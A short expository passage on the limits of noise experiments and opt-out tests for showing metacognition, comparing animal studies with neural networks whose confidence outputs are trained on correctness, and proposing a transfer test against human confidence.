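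A noise experiment alone can't establish that a network resembles a mind, because it only shows which internal quantities the confidence depends on, and very different systems can share that dependence. For example, people, the classifiers of Webb and colleagues, and a simple fixed-threshold rule can all become more confident as noise makes them less accurate. This match is a reason to take the rule seriously as a model of confidence, but not a reason to conclude that the rule has a mind.

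Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty even without injecting noise. An animal that declines a memory test, for example, might be responding to a complicated picture instead of a weak memory. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* finds that none of the tests it reviews entirely rules out explanations other than metacognition. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes a strict view on which the animal must represent its own mental state, not just respond to an internal cue.

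Animals can learn to decline certain trials by association, without judging how likely they are to be wrong. To rule this out, researchers have changed the task or the stimuli, or delayed feedback until after a series of trials, and tested whether the animal still declined the right trials. Such tests matter even more for networks, because developers often train a confidence output directly on which answers were right. A comparable test would use kinds of questions on which the confidence output was never trained, and compare the network's confidence with people's confidence on the same questions.
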